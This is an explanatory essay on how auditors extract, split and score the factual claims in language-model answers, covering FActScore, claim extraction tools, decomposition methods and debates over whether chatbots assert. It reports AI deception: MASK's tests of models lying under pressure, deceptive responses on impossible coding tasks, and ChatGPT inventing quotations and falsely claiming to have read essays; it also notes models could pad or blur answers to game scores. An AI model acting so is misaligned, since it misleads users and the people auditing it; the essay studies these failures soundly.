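# How to identify, compare and score the claims a language model makes

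## From a model's answer to a list of checkable claims

People who audit a language model want to know how much of its output is true, or how often its answers conflict with one another. Many of them split each answer into claims, which are statements that an auditor attributes to the model's output and that could be true or false. They then compare each claim with a source or with other claims, and turn the results into a score. Each step involves choices, and different choices can give quite different scores for the same text.

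Take two invented answers about Marie Curie, which the same model gave on different days:

> Answer A: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and, eight years later, the one in Chemistry. The second was probably more deserved."

> Answer B: "Curie, who was born in Poland, won her chemistry prize in 1910."

### Why the whole answer is too large a unit

Answer B gives the wrong year for Curie's chemistry prize, which she received in 1911. Its claim about her birthplace is much easier to defend. A grader who must mark all of B as true or false can record only one of these findings.

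Longer answers are harder to mark as simply right or wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of about 35 separate facts in each biography written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and about 4.4 in each sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others, so even a sentence is too large to get a single verdict. Some earlier graders labelled such sentences "partially supported", which leaves a lot to each grader's judgement. Others failed any sentence that contained an error, so a biography with one error per sentence would score as badly as a fabricated one.

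The unit can also change which model looks better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares four of the company's models on prompts typical of ChatGPT's users, by the share of claims that are wrong and by the share of answers with at least one major error. In the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the reasoning model o3 does slightly better than the older GPT-4o by claims (12.7% incorrect, against 12.9%) but worse by answers (22.0% with a major error, against 20.6%). The gaps are small and may be noise, and the count by answers leaves out minor errors. But o3's answers also contained more correct claims (7.7 on average, against 6.8), and an answer with more claims has more chances to include an error.

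The size of an improvement also depends on whether claims or whole answers are counted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, that model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of its predecessor GPT-5.2, while its full answers were only 18% less likely to contain any error. Both figures can describe the same change. In a made-up example where each answer holds ten claims and each claim independently has a 15% chance of being false, about 80% of answers contain an error (1 − 0.85¹⁰). Reducing the chance per claim by a third, to 10%, lowers that share to about 65%, a relative drop of about 19%.

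The case for a smaller unit is even stronger for consistency, because consistency is a relation between statements. Answers A and B seem to agree on where Curie was born and to conflict on the chemistry prize, and B has nothing about physics, so no single relation holds between the two answers as a whole. An auditor can report this only after picking out the statements that bear on each other.

### Claims, assertions and propositions

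An auditor can hold a model to a claim only if the model asserted it, meaning that it put the claim forward as true. Asserting differs from quoting, supposing, joking or asking. If a model writes "Some websites give 1910 as the year of the prize", it has not asserted that 1910 is the right year. In 1919, the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a thought from the assertion of it. An ordinary indicative sentence contains both, but a question can contain the same thought without anyone asserting it.

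Most philosophers now call what a sentence expresses in its context a proposition; Frege called it a thought. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" do. The same sentence can also express different propositions in different contexts. "She won it in 1911" expresses one proposition in a text about Curie and another in a text about a tennis player. P. F. Strawson pointed out in 1952 that "The conductor is a bachelor" and "The conductor is married" need not conflict, since the speakers may have two conductors in mind. Truth and contradiction are properties of propositions, but an auditor has only the sentences to work from.

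Philosophers dispute whether propositions exist. W. V. O. Quine thought that nobody had made the idea of two sentences "meaning the same" clear enough to rely on. Auditors don't have to settle whether propositions exist, but they face Quine's problem whenever they count two wordings as one claim.

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "Curie was born in Warsaw", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where a contradiction means that the two texts cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Either people or a trained model can do the labelling. Auditors use NLI to test whether a passage from an encyclopedia supports a claim, with the passage as the first text and the claim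 as the second, and to test whether two claims conflict.

### Truth, support, consistency and honesty

An audit can report that a model's claims are true, that a source supports them, that they are consistent with each other, or that the model believes them. Published scores often fail to distinguish these four findings.

Whether a claim is true depends on the world, while whether it is supported depends on the reference someone checks it against, such as a set of documents, an answer key or search results. Min and colleagues chose to measure support because sources disagree and readers trust some more than others. A claim can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. The researchers took 30 of ChatGPT's statements about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere, a real book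 that Wikipedia did not mention. In another case, a sentence in Wikipedia said a film had won its director several awards, while a table in Wikipedia listed only one. The sentence was wrong, so a claim that repeated it would have been false despite having support.

An auditor can check a model's consistency without a reference answer. If the model gives 1910 for the chemistry prize today and 1911 tomorrow, at least one answer is false. But a model that wrongly gives 1910 every time will pass this check.

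Honesty is about the relation between what a model asserts and what it believes. *Representation Engineering* (2023) puts the contrast this way: a truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods, and an honest one asserts what it thinks is true. A false statement may therefore come from ignorance or from lying. (The paper also describes honesty as "consistency" between outputs and beliefs. In this terminology consistency holds only between claims.)

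It is hard to find out what a model believes, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer belief from behaviour. They ask the model about a fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and treat a stable answer as the belief. If the answers are inconsistent, they record "no belief". Then they put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a misleading press release, and compare what it writes with the stable answer. They count a mismatch as a lie. Their definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe the statement, but they build that intent into the scenarios and do not check it separately.

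Across 27 models, none newer than early 2025, more computing power in training was associated with more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honesty under pressure (−0.60). OpenAI's system card also describes two models with similar accuracy but different rates of deception. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking and o3 correctly answered 55% and 54% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. In coding tasks that the models could not complete, graders classed 17% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's.

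The stand-in may not be reliable, since a stable answer might be only a stable habit of phrasing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. The text of Answer B doesn't show whether "1910" was a mistake or a lie.

### FActScore, the first well-known version of the procedure

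FActScore is the best-known early form of the standard method for turning an answer into a score. Min and colleagues selected 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a public database, and asked three systems for a biography of each. The systems were ChatGPT, the older, related model InstructGPT, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers.

InstructGPT then broke each sentence into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list. A sentence about an actress who stars in the romantic comedy series *Love and Destiny*, which premiered in 2019, becomes three facts: she stars in it, it is a romantic comedy series, it premiered in 2019. (How small such a unit should be is still in dispute.) Other annotators searched English Wikipedia and marked each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. "Not supported"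 covered both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it does not mention. For an answer *y* with a list of facts *A* and a reference *C*, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of facts in } A}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over all the prompts it did not decline to answer. This is a measure of factual precision, the share of a text's claims that the reference supports. It ignores factual recall, the share of the facts an answer should contain that it does contain.

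The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably debate whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting them. When two annotators labelled the same facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system wrote the biographies. But about 70% of their disagreements were over debatable facts, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced one music video.

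ChatGPT scored 58.3%, InstructGPT 42.5% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores don't measure how current models perform.

The way irrelevant facts are counted can change these scores substantially. Annotators labeled a fact "irrelevant" if it was off topic or depended on an earlier error, such as a detail about a television show in which the person never appeared. They did not check these facts against Wikipedia, but the facts still count in the denominator. ChatGPT's results were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% declined. Excluding the declined share leaves 85.8%, and 50.0 divided by 85.8 gives the 58.3% score. Excluding the irrelevant facts as well raises ChatGPT's score to about 65%. PerplexityAI, which often copied unrelated search results, rises from 71.5% to about 85%.

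Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated version. It retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, places them before the fact in a prompt, and asks a language model "True or False?". The paper's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but that holds only if one picks the best variant for each system, which requires the human score that the automation was meant to replace. The researchers recommend two variants. The one built on the open model LLaMA differed from the human scores by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The one that used ChatGPT as the grader differed by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points, respectively.

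The error rate also concerns totals, so wrong verdicts can cancel out. A grader that accepts ten unsupported facts and rejects ten supported ones still gets the total right. ChatGPT was the better judge of single facts, but most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as "supported", so its totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were too high.

Later work confirms that the score depends heavily on the system that computes it. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the procedure with openly available models and ran it on biographies that the original team had published. ChatGPT's biographies scored 71.6% and 60.4% under the two original automated versions and 46.5% under the new one. The ranking of the ten models stayed the same, except that GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which were close together at the top, changed places under one version. An automated score of this kind is therefore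 decent evidence that one model is more accurate than another, but poor evidence of how often either is right.

Developers still follow the same basic steps. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI had o3 list the factual claims in each answer, then check them in batches of ten with a web browser and mark each as true, false or unsure. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*, a software vendor's summary of the results, reports that 1.0% of GPT-5's claims and 5.7% of o3's were wrong on FActScore's prompts. These rates are not directly comparable with the 42% of ChatGPT's facts that failed in 2023. The models have surely improved, but the grader, the reference and the labels have also changed, and o3 graded its own answers as well as those of other models.

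### What the two Curie answers leave to the auditor

Run the procedure on Answers A and B and the questions start at once.

- Is the last sentence of A a claim? "Probably" softens it, and no archive records which prize a scientist deserved more.
- How many claims are there? "Born in Warsaw in 1867" could count as one or two. If B holds two claims and the birthplace passes, B scores 50%; count "Curie won a chemistry prize" separately and it scores 67%.
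- What should replace "she", "the second" and "the one in Chemistry" once the sentences stand alone? The year 1911 appears nowhere in A. An auditor has to work it out from "eight years later".
- Do "born in Warsaw" and "born in Poland" make the same claim, or does one entail the other? Either way someone has to supply the geography, and in 1867 Warsaw was under Russian rule.
- Do the answers contradict each other about the chemistry prize? They do if B's "chemistry prize" is the Nobel Prize, which B never names.
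- If they do conflict, is that one inconsistency in two answers, or one among all the pairs of claims that an auditor could compare? And how many more times should somebody ask before calling the model inconsistent about Curie?
- Which reference decides, and how strictly? Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and A leaves them out.
- Should B lose marks for omitting the physics prize, and should a year that is off by one cost as much as an invented prize would?

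## Which outputs count as assertions

Someone can say a meaningful, true sentence without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives the example of a person who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. Auditors meet similar cases when a model writes a story or quotes a website. But some philosophers think that chatbots never assert anything. If they are right, "the model claimed that Curie won in 1910" is, strictly speaking, false whatever the model wrote.

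### The dispute over chatbot assertion

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for an entity to be able to assert. It must produce outputs with a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict the next piece of text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is at most to be statistically likely. Further training for correctness, or for staying close to sources, may give the outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even models trained this way fail the second requirement.

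To sanction a speaker, in their sense, is to make it lose credibility in a way that is bad for it. Williams and Bayne explain that this requires others to track the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to that tracking, and the loss of credibility to go against the speaker's interests. Users do track how reliable chatbots are, and human ratings shape models during training, so chatbots may well meet the first two conditions. To show why these aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It still seems odd to credit the thermometer with assertions, because it has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn think that having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to ascribe either to current chatbots. But they don't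 explain what interests are, so the condition that rules out chatbots is the least developed part of their argument.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from Paul Grice's theory of conversation, which treats talk as a joint activity. Cooperative speakers give proper weight to their listener's goal and act accordingly, an attitude Almotahari calls "discursive respect". Listeners who benefit from this respect owe it in return, since otherwise they would be free riding. But people don't owe discursive respect to present-day models, so the models can't have shown it to people and are not cooperative speakers. In the best cases, assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation, and Almotahari infers that a speaker incapable of cooperating cannot assert.

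Someone impressed by how well models track their users' goals might dispute the premise that people owe models nothing. Almotahari also grants that his use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology, and that others might apply the word to more kinds of speech. He suggests that people may learn from a model as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

Williams and Bayne think that the case for chatbot assertion is too strong to dismiss. Chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, warning, pretending and quoting, and they can often defend a statement or retract it when challenged. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did that day. She has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and has those only partly, so they call her answer "proto-assertion". They put chatbots in the same category, partly because researchers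 have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. By shifting these patterns, the researchers could make a model treat false statements as true. A thermometer doesn't qualify for proto-assertion, because it cannot explain its readings or do anything else with language.

Williams and Bayne also consider two compromises. One treats the chatbot as a proxy through which a person or company makes assertions, but in an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot it is hard to say who that would be. The other, from Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), treats the conversation as a kind of make-believe. Williams and Bayne object that this gives chatbots the same status as pocket calculators. The dispute may be partly about what "assertion" means, since Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that machine outputs satisfy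 different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate what a chatbot's sentence means from whether the chatbot means anything by it. If Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they hold that the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, whether or not Claude has a mind or any intention to communicate. They base this on the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human language, which also allow people's words to differ from what they had in mind. This contradicts an influential view, going back to Grice, that meaningful language requires an intention to communicate. They point out that people who complain about a chatbot's "hallucinations" already assume that its words have meanings, since a fabricated quotation is only a fault if the words refer to a real text.

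### What an audit needs from the dispute

An auditor who scores truth needs sentences that can be true or false, and on Stone and Stojnić's position, a model's outputs include them. The auditor can check these sentences without supposing that the model asserts anything, just as one can check a clock against a time signal. The auditor can also score consistency this way, because "Curie won in 1910" and "Curie won in 1911" conflict no matter who or what produced them.

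To assert something is to represent oneself as believing it or having grounds for it, as Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assertion and Belief*. A falsehood is therefore a lie only if the speaker has beliefs to misrepresent and, on Ren and colleagues' definition, also intends to deceive. It can also be unclear who is making an assertion. If a model drafts a misleading press release, as in one of Ren and colleagues' scenarios, and a company publishes it, one could say that the company lied and the model helped. Butlin and Viebahn discuss such "proxy assertions", which AI systems can generate on behalf of people.

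But even an audit of truth alone needs some notion of assertion, or it would penalize fiction for being untrue. A less demanding notion is enough for this purpose. An answer asserts a claim if a reasonable reader of the whole exchange would take the answer to present it as fact. An auditor can apply this test to each sentence without deciding whether the model has a mind.

### Keeping the sentences that someone could check

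Many tools for extracting claims keep only those that someone could verify. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a well-known example, gives a language model each sentence along with the three sentences before it and the one after it. The model returns either a list of claims or "No verifiable claim".

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) wrote a detailed rule of this kind for human annotators in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. A sentence passes if it contains something that evidence could objectively show to be true or false, and that is specific enough for a fact-checker to know how to find such evidence. Annotators do not look for the evidence themselves, and they ignore whether the sentence is relevant to the question. Some other tools select claims by "check-worthiness", such as public interest or potential harm, which Metropolitansky and Larson consider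 too subjective.

A checkable sentence is not always an assertion, since it may be part of a story, and a model's answer can include assertions that nobody can check.

The last sentence of Answer A, "The second was probably more deserved", is an opinion. It asserts an evaluation that nobody could check, so a verifiability rule would drop it. The choice affects the score. Suppose an auditor finds four factual claims in A, all of which the reference supports. Without the opinion, A scores 100%; if the opinion stays in and the grader marks it as unsupported, A scores 80%. (The word "probably" raises a separate problem, which is how to score hedged claims.)

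Many sentences mix opinion with fact, and only the factual part should be kept. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction tool, Claimify, rewrites such sentences before splitting them. For example, it deleted "mind blowing" but kept the number in a sentence about how an explosion could spin a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds — up to 600 rotations per second".

Questions usually assert nothing. Factcheck-GPT, another of the tools that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, classes questions and commands as "non-claims". A rule based on grammar correctly drops "Who shared the physics prize with her?", but it also drops "Did you know that Curie turned down the 1911 prize?", which would leave many readers believing that she did.

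Instructions are neither true nor false, and the annotators' guidelines exclude advice. In a medical answer, this can remove the most important sentence. Annotators would exclude "Take eight tablets a day" from the audit but keep "The maximum dose is eight tablets a day", though a reader might act on either.

The guidelines also exclude sentences about the model's inability to answer, such as a report that the search results contained nothing on a topic. But such a report asserts that a search took place and found nothing. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. When she caught it inventing quotations, ChatGPT said that it could usually read posts on Medium but had failed to retrieve one from Substack. It hadn't read the Medium posts either. An auditor who discards every sentence about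 what the model could not do may miss false excuses like this one.

Sentences in fiction and role play can look exactly like factual claims. If a user asks for a short story in which Curie emigrates to Brazil, "Curie moved to Brazil in 1895" is checkable and false, but it isn't an assertion. An extractor given only the sentence would keep it and count it as an error. Often the only sign of fiction is in the user's request, and Metropolitansky and Larson had to add the user's question to most of the prompts they compared.

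An answer that quotes someone asserts that they said something, whether or not it endorses what they said. The extracted claim should therefore include the speaker. For example, ChatGPT told Guinzburg that one of her essays described Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown", a line she had never written. An extractor that dropped the attribution would be left with an opinion about Instagram, discard it as unverifiable, and miss the fabricated quotation.

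It can also be hard to tell where a quotation ends. One answer in Metropolitansky and Larson's data begins with "According to CNN", followed by praise for solar power and a forecast that it could dominate the US electricity grid within 10 years. The forecast might be CNN's or the chatbot's own.

A conditional asserts a connection between its parts without asserting either part. An answer that says "If Curie was born in 1867, she was 44 when she received the chemistry prize" doesn't assert either her birth year or her age. Metropolitansky and Larson require that the source text entail every extracted claim, so an extractor should keep the conditional whole rather than split it into two claims.

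The extractors are usually language models, so it matters whether they can tell an assertion from other uses of the same words. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 12 models with sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Philosophers call this puzzle Moore's paradox: the sentence could be true, but it is absurd to assert. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is a pupil who reads the first half from a worksheet and adds the rest as her own comment. This change of context raised the rate at which models accepted the sentence as sensible by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

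Most of the models can therefore distinguish reading aloud from asserting, at least in this case. But their written reasoning suggests that they recalled Moore's paradox and applied a rule. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. The models may do worse on cases without a famous name, such as an ironic remark in the middle of a long answer.

### What an answer conveys without stating it

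"Her second Nobel Prize was for chemistry" states which field the prize was for and assumes that she had already won a Nobel Prize. The assumption remains if the sentence is negated or turned into a question, which is a standard test for a presupposition. Metropolitansky and Larson's guidelines tell annotators to extract presuppositions at least when the rest of the sentence is unverifiable. For example, annotators should extract the claim that there is a partnership from "The partnership between Company X and Company Y illustrates the power of innovation".

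False presuppositions are awkward to count. Suppose an answer about Marie Curie includes the sentence "Her third Nobel Prize was for medicine". If the auditor extracts only the claim about the field, the grader has to judge a prize that never existed. Adding "Curie won a third Nobel Prize" as a separate claim makes the error explicit, but the answer may then lose marks for it twice.

It isn't always obvious what a sentence presupposes, either. Metropolitansky and Larson found that one of their prompts had turned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" into a plain statement about light. They counted this as a mistake because the original only reports Einstein's view. But a writer who says that someone "recognised" something normally accepts it too, so one could equally argue that the change was correct. If the original had said "Einstein's belief", the change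 would clearly have been a mistake.

An implicature is something listeners infer beyond what a speaker says because they assume the speaker is being cooperative. If a user asks which Nobel Prizes Curie won and the model answers "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics", the user will conclude that she won only one. The answer is true and doesn't entail this false conclusion, so an extractor that follows the entailment requirement must leave the conclusion out, and the answer scores 100% for precision. A measure of factual recall could detect the missing prize. Even if Almotahari is right that models are not cooperative speakers, users will still draw such inferences, and an audit of precision will miss the false ones.

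### How well people and programs apply the rule

Metropolitansky and Larson tested how far people agree on which sentences contain a verifiable claim. They used BingCheck, a set of 396 answers by Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which they split into 6,490 sentences. Three annotators, one of whom co-wrote the paper, first practised on two rounds of nine answers each and discussed their disagreements. Two annotators then labelled each remaining answer independently.

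The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that the annotators showed and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the final round. In 82% of the sentences in the final round, both annotators were highly confident, and for these alpha reached 0.86.

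The annotators seem to have learned a shared convention, since with written guidelines alone they reached an alpha of only 0.44. They ultimately counted 63% of the sentences as containing a factual claim. At that rate, an alpha of 0.72 means that two trained annotators still disagreed on about 13% of sentences. The author on the team settled disagreements in the final round. The labels were later used as the answer key in a comparison that included the authors' own tool, so they aren't entirely independent of it.

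A label for the whole sentence is also little help in judging whether a tool extracted the right claims from it. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate this with "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". Suppose Method A extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while Method B extracts one claim about the 50 stars and another about the 13 stripes. Scored by sentence, the two methods do equally well, because both found a claim in a sentence that contains one.

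Their alternative, element-level coverage, breaks the sentence into separate pieces of information and labels each as verifiable or unverifiable. The flag sentence has three elements: the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes. Only the last two are verifiable. Method A gets all three wrong because it misses those two and includes the first, while Method B gets all three right.

The measure counts a verifiable element as covered even if the claims only imply it, but counts an unverifiable element against a method only if a claim states it outright. For example, a text might say that survival rates tripled after a drug's approval, "highlighting the power of modern medicine". An extractor can keep the claim about survival without a penalty, even though that claim hints at the power of medicine.

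Metropolitansky and Larson applied the measure to four extraction tools, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o: VeriScore, Claimify, SAFE and DnD. SAFE builds on FActScore's prompt for splitting sentences, while DnD splits sentences and adds missing context in one step. Neither has instructions for sentences without a factual claim.

| Tool | Sentences that yield at least one claim | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements not stated |
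|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 58.3% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 98.7% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 96.5% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

SAFE and DnD found claims in nearly every sentence, including advice and opinions. VeriScore left out nearly all of the unverifiable material, but also 44% of the verifiable elements. These figures come from the developers of Claimify, a rival tool, and GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged their coverage. The developers checked 80 sentences by hand and found the elements sound in 76 of them. VeriScore's disadvantage also depends on the model. On macro F1, which combines success at including verifiable material and leaving out unverifiable material, Claimify led VeriScore by 83.7 to 62.5 with GPT-4o, but the two tools were only 0.1 points apart with Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.

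### The cost of selecting by verifiability

An extractor that keeps only some of the facts in an answer can raise or lower its score. Suppose a hypothetical answer has 20 checkable facts, four of them false, so its factual precision is 80%. If the extractor keeps 11 facts, the score will be 100% if the nine it drops include all the false ones, and 64% if all nine are true. Two models with different writing styles could therefore get different scores from the same tool even if they are equally accurate.

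Even a perfect extractor would leave out misleading content that can't be checked. When Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to her first essay, it called the piece "stunning" and praised her "unflinching emotional clarity" without having retrieved the text. A verifiability rule would discard this praise as opinion, although a reader would infer from it that ChatGPT had read the essay.

Audits also exclude vague statements. Claimify found nothing verifiable in a sentence about "many archaeological discoveries" that had changed people's understanding of history, because the sentence named none of them. It also dropped the prediction that a medical technology "could revolutionize transplantation". If a model replaces specific claims that might be wrong with sentences like these, it will make fewer checkable errors, and its precision may rise while its answers become less useful. Auditors can show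 this by publishing, with the score, the share of sentences they dropped, and by having someone read a sample of those sentences.

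## How finely to split an answer into claims

Suppose a model writes "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1910". Only the last year is wrong. An auditor who treats the sentence as one claim must reject it, so it scores 0 out of 1. If the auditor splits it into one claim for each prize, it scores 1 out of 2. If the two prizes and the two dates are all separate claims, it scores 3 out of 4. Factual precision therefore ranges from 0% to 75% depending only on how the auditor splits the sentence.

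An entirely true sentence scores 100% however many claims it is split into, but the split still affects the score of the whole answer. This is because a true sentence that yields eight claims counts eight times as much as a false sentence that yields one.

### Where the idea of an atomic claim comes from

Most tools aim for atomic claims, which are meant to carry one piece of information each. The idea is older than language models. In lectures published in 1918, the philosopher Bertrand Russell described atomic facts, in which an individual has a property or stands in a relation to other individuals, and which make up all other facts. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) points out that Russell's facts are conditions in the world that make sentences true or false, while people who build auditing tools use "atomic fact" for the sentence itself.

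Russell's definition doesn't explain how to find the atomic parts of an ordinary sentence. For this, Wanner and colleagues turn to a theory of meaning that grew out of Donald Davidson's work in 1967. Davidson proposed that sentences about actions refer to events. Later "neo-Davidsonian" versions describe each event with one-place predicates, which give it a property, and two-place predicates, which relate it to something else. The second half of the Curie sentence becomes

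$$\exists e\,[\text{winning}(e) \wedge \text{agent}(e, \text{Curie}) \wedge \text{object}(e, \text{chemistry prize}) \wedge \text{time}(e, 1910)]$$

In words, there was an event *e*, *e* was a winning, Curie was the winner, the chemistry prize was what she won, and *e* happened in 1910. If events count as individuals, these predicates are properties and relations in Russell's sense.

The formula lists the pieces of information, but an auditor can't simply cut it at each "and" sign (∧). The opening "there was an event" applies to all four parts together. Taken alone, the last part says only that something happened in 1910, which is true. Each claim therefore has to repeat enough of the sentence to identify the event, as in "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910". (How much it must repeat is a separate problem, lost context.)

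Wanner and colleagues used the theory to write examples for a language model to imitate. They took the 21 example sentences behind FActScore's prompt and split them by hand into the smallest units they could find, each a property of one individual or a relation between two. They did not count existence as a property, so their lists contain no claims like "Curie existed". They also allowed the units to depend on one another. Ludwig Wittgenstein had a similar theory of elementary propositions but required them to be independent. He gave up that theory partly because claims about colour don't meet this requirement, since a spot that is red all over can't also be green.

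### The same biographies, split in seven ways

Wanner and colleagues tested how much the way of splitting affects a score. They used biographies that Min and colleagues had released, in which 12 models from 2023 or earlier each wrote about the same 500 people. They split these biographies in different ways and used the same automated checker each time.

Five of the seven methods prompted GPT-3.5 with an instruction and some worked examples. Their prompts were FActScore's, a version of it with fewer examples, those of two other research projects (WiCE and Chen et al.), and a new one based on Russell and Davidson. The sixth method also gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The seventh, PredPatt, used rules to extract fragments from such an analysis, and GPT-3.5 then turned the fragments into sentences.

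| Method | Claims per biography | Claims that the source sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Davidson | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |
| FActScore, fewer examples | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.3% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Chen et al. | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| FActScore | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
| WiCE | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |

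The third column is DecompScore, a measure from Wanner and colleagues. It counts the claims that the original sentence supports, using the same kind of checker as FActScore but checking against that sentence instead of Wikipedia. They prefer the method with the highest count, especially if reading the claims confirms that they are small and cover the whole sentence. Their own method scores highest by a wide margin, with more than twice as many supported claims as WiCE.

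As long as the splitting method worked reasonably well, it affected the average FActScores less than the Curie sentence might suggest. Without PredPatt, the averages range only from 33.0% to 35.3%, and the finest and coarsest methods have the same average. One reason may be that the extra claims were true about as often as the rest. FActScore also penalizes short outputs, which may have lowered the result for WiCE.

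PredPatt turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". It also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4 came first under the other six methods but third under PredPatt, with 35.6%, behind ChatGPT (36.8%) and the much weaker Alpaca 65B (36.5%). The source sentence supported 94% of the claims that PredPatt took from Alpaca's biographies, but only 83% of those from GPT-4's, which were far longer. A poor splitter can apparently lower one model's score more than another's because of how the models write.

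The examples in a prompt seem to affect how an answer is split more than the instruction does. FActScore's prompt and the one from Chen et al. had different instructions but the same examples, and they split the sentence about Nash identically. Using fewer examples also made little difference. But the hand-written examples based on Russell and Davidson, in a prompt otherwise much like FActScore's, produced a third more claims. An auditor who publishes only the instruction therefore omits the part of the prompt that probably determines the number of claims.

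### Why more claims need not mean a better split

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a tool could get a high count of supported claims by paraphrasing the same claim many times. Scoring by percentage would not solve the problem. WiCE would come first with 98.1%, ahead of the Russell and Davidson method with 96.0%, but a tool that returned every sentence unchanged would score 100%. Wanner and colleagues define DecompScore as a count, although *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes it as a proportion.

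Repetition is common in practice. Wanner and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt often produces claims that add one detail at a time. Applied to "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911", this style might give:

- Curie won a prize.
- Curie won a Nobel Prize.
- Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine.
- Curie won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1911.

The sentence contains one error, the field, but two of the four claims are false. The last claim is false even though the only detail it adds, the year, is right for her second prize. The first two claims are easy to get right, so a model could raise its score by padding its answers with claims like them.

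In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), three of the authors rated how 25 answers had been split into claims, without knowing which method had produced each split. The claims from FActScore's prompt scored well on completeness but close to zero on uniqueness, because they overlapped so much. Some were also trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

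Huang suggests three measures, which together make it harder to do well with a bad split. Completeness is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the claims taken together entail the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. The third, semantic entropy, measures how varied the claims are. Two claims go into the same cluster if either entails the other, and the score is

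$$-\sum_C P(C) \log P(C)$$

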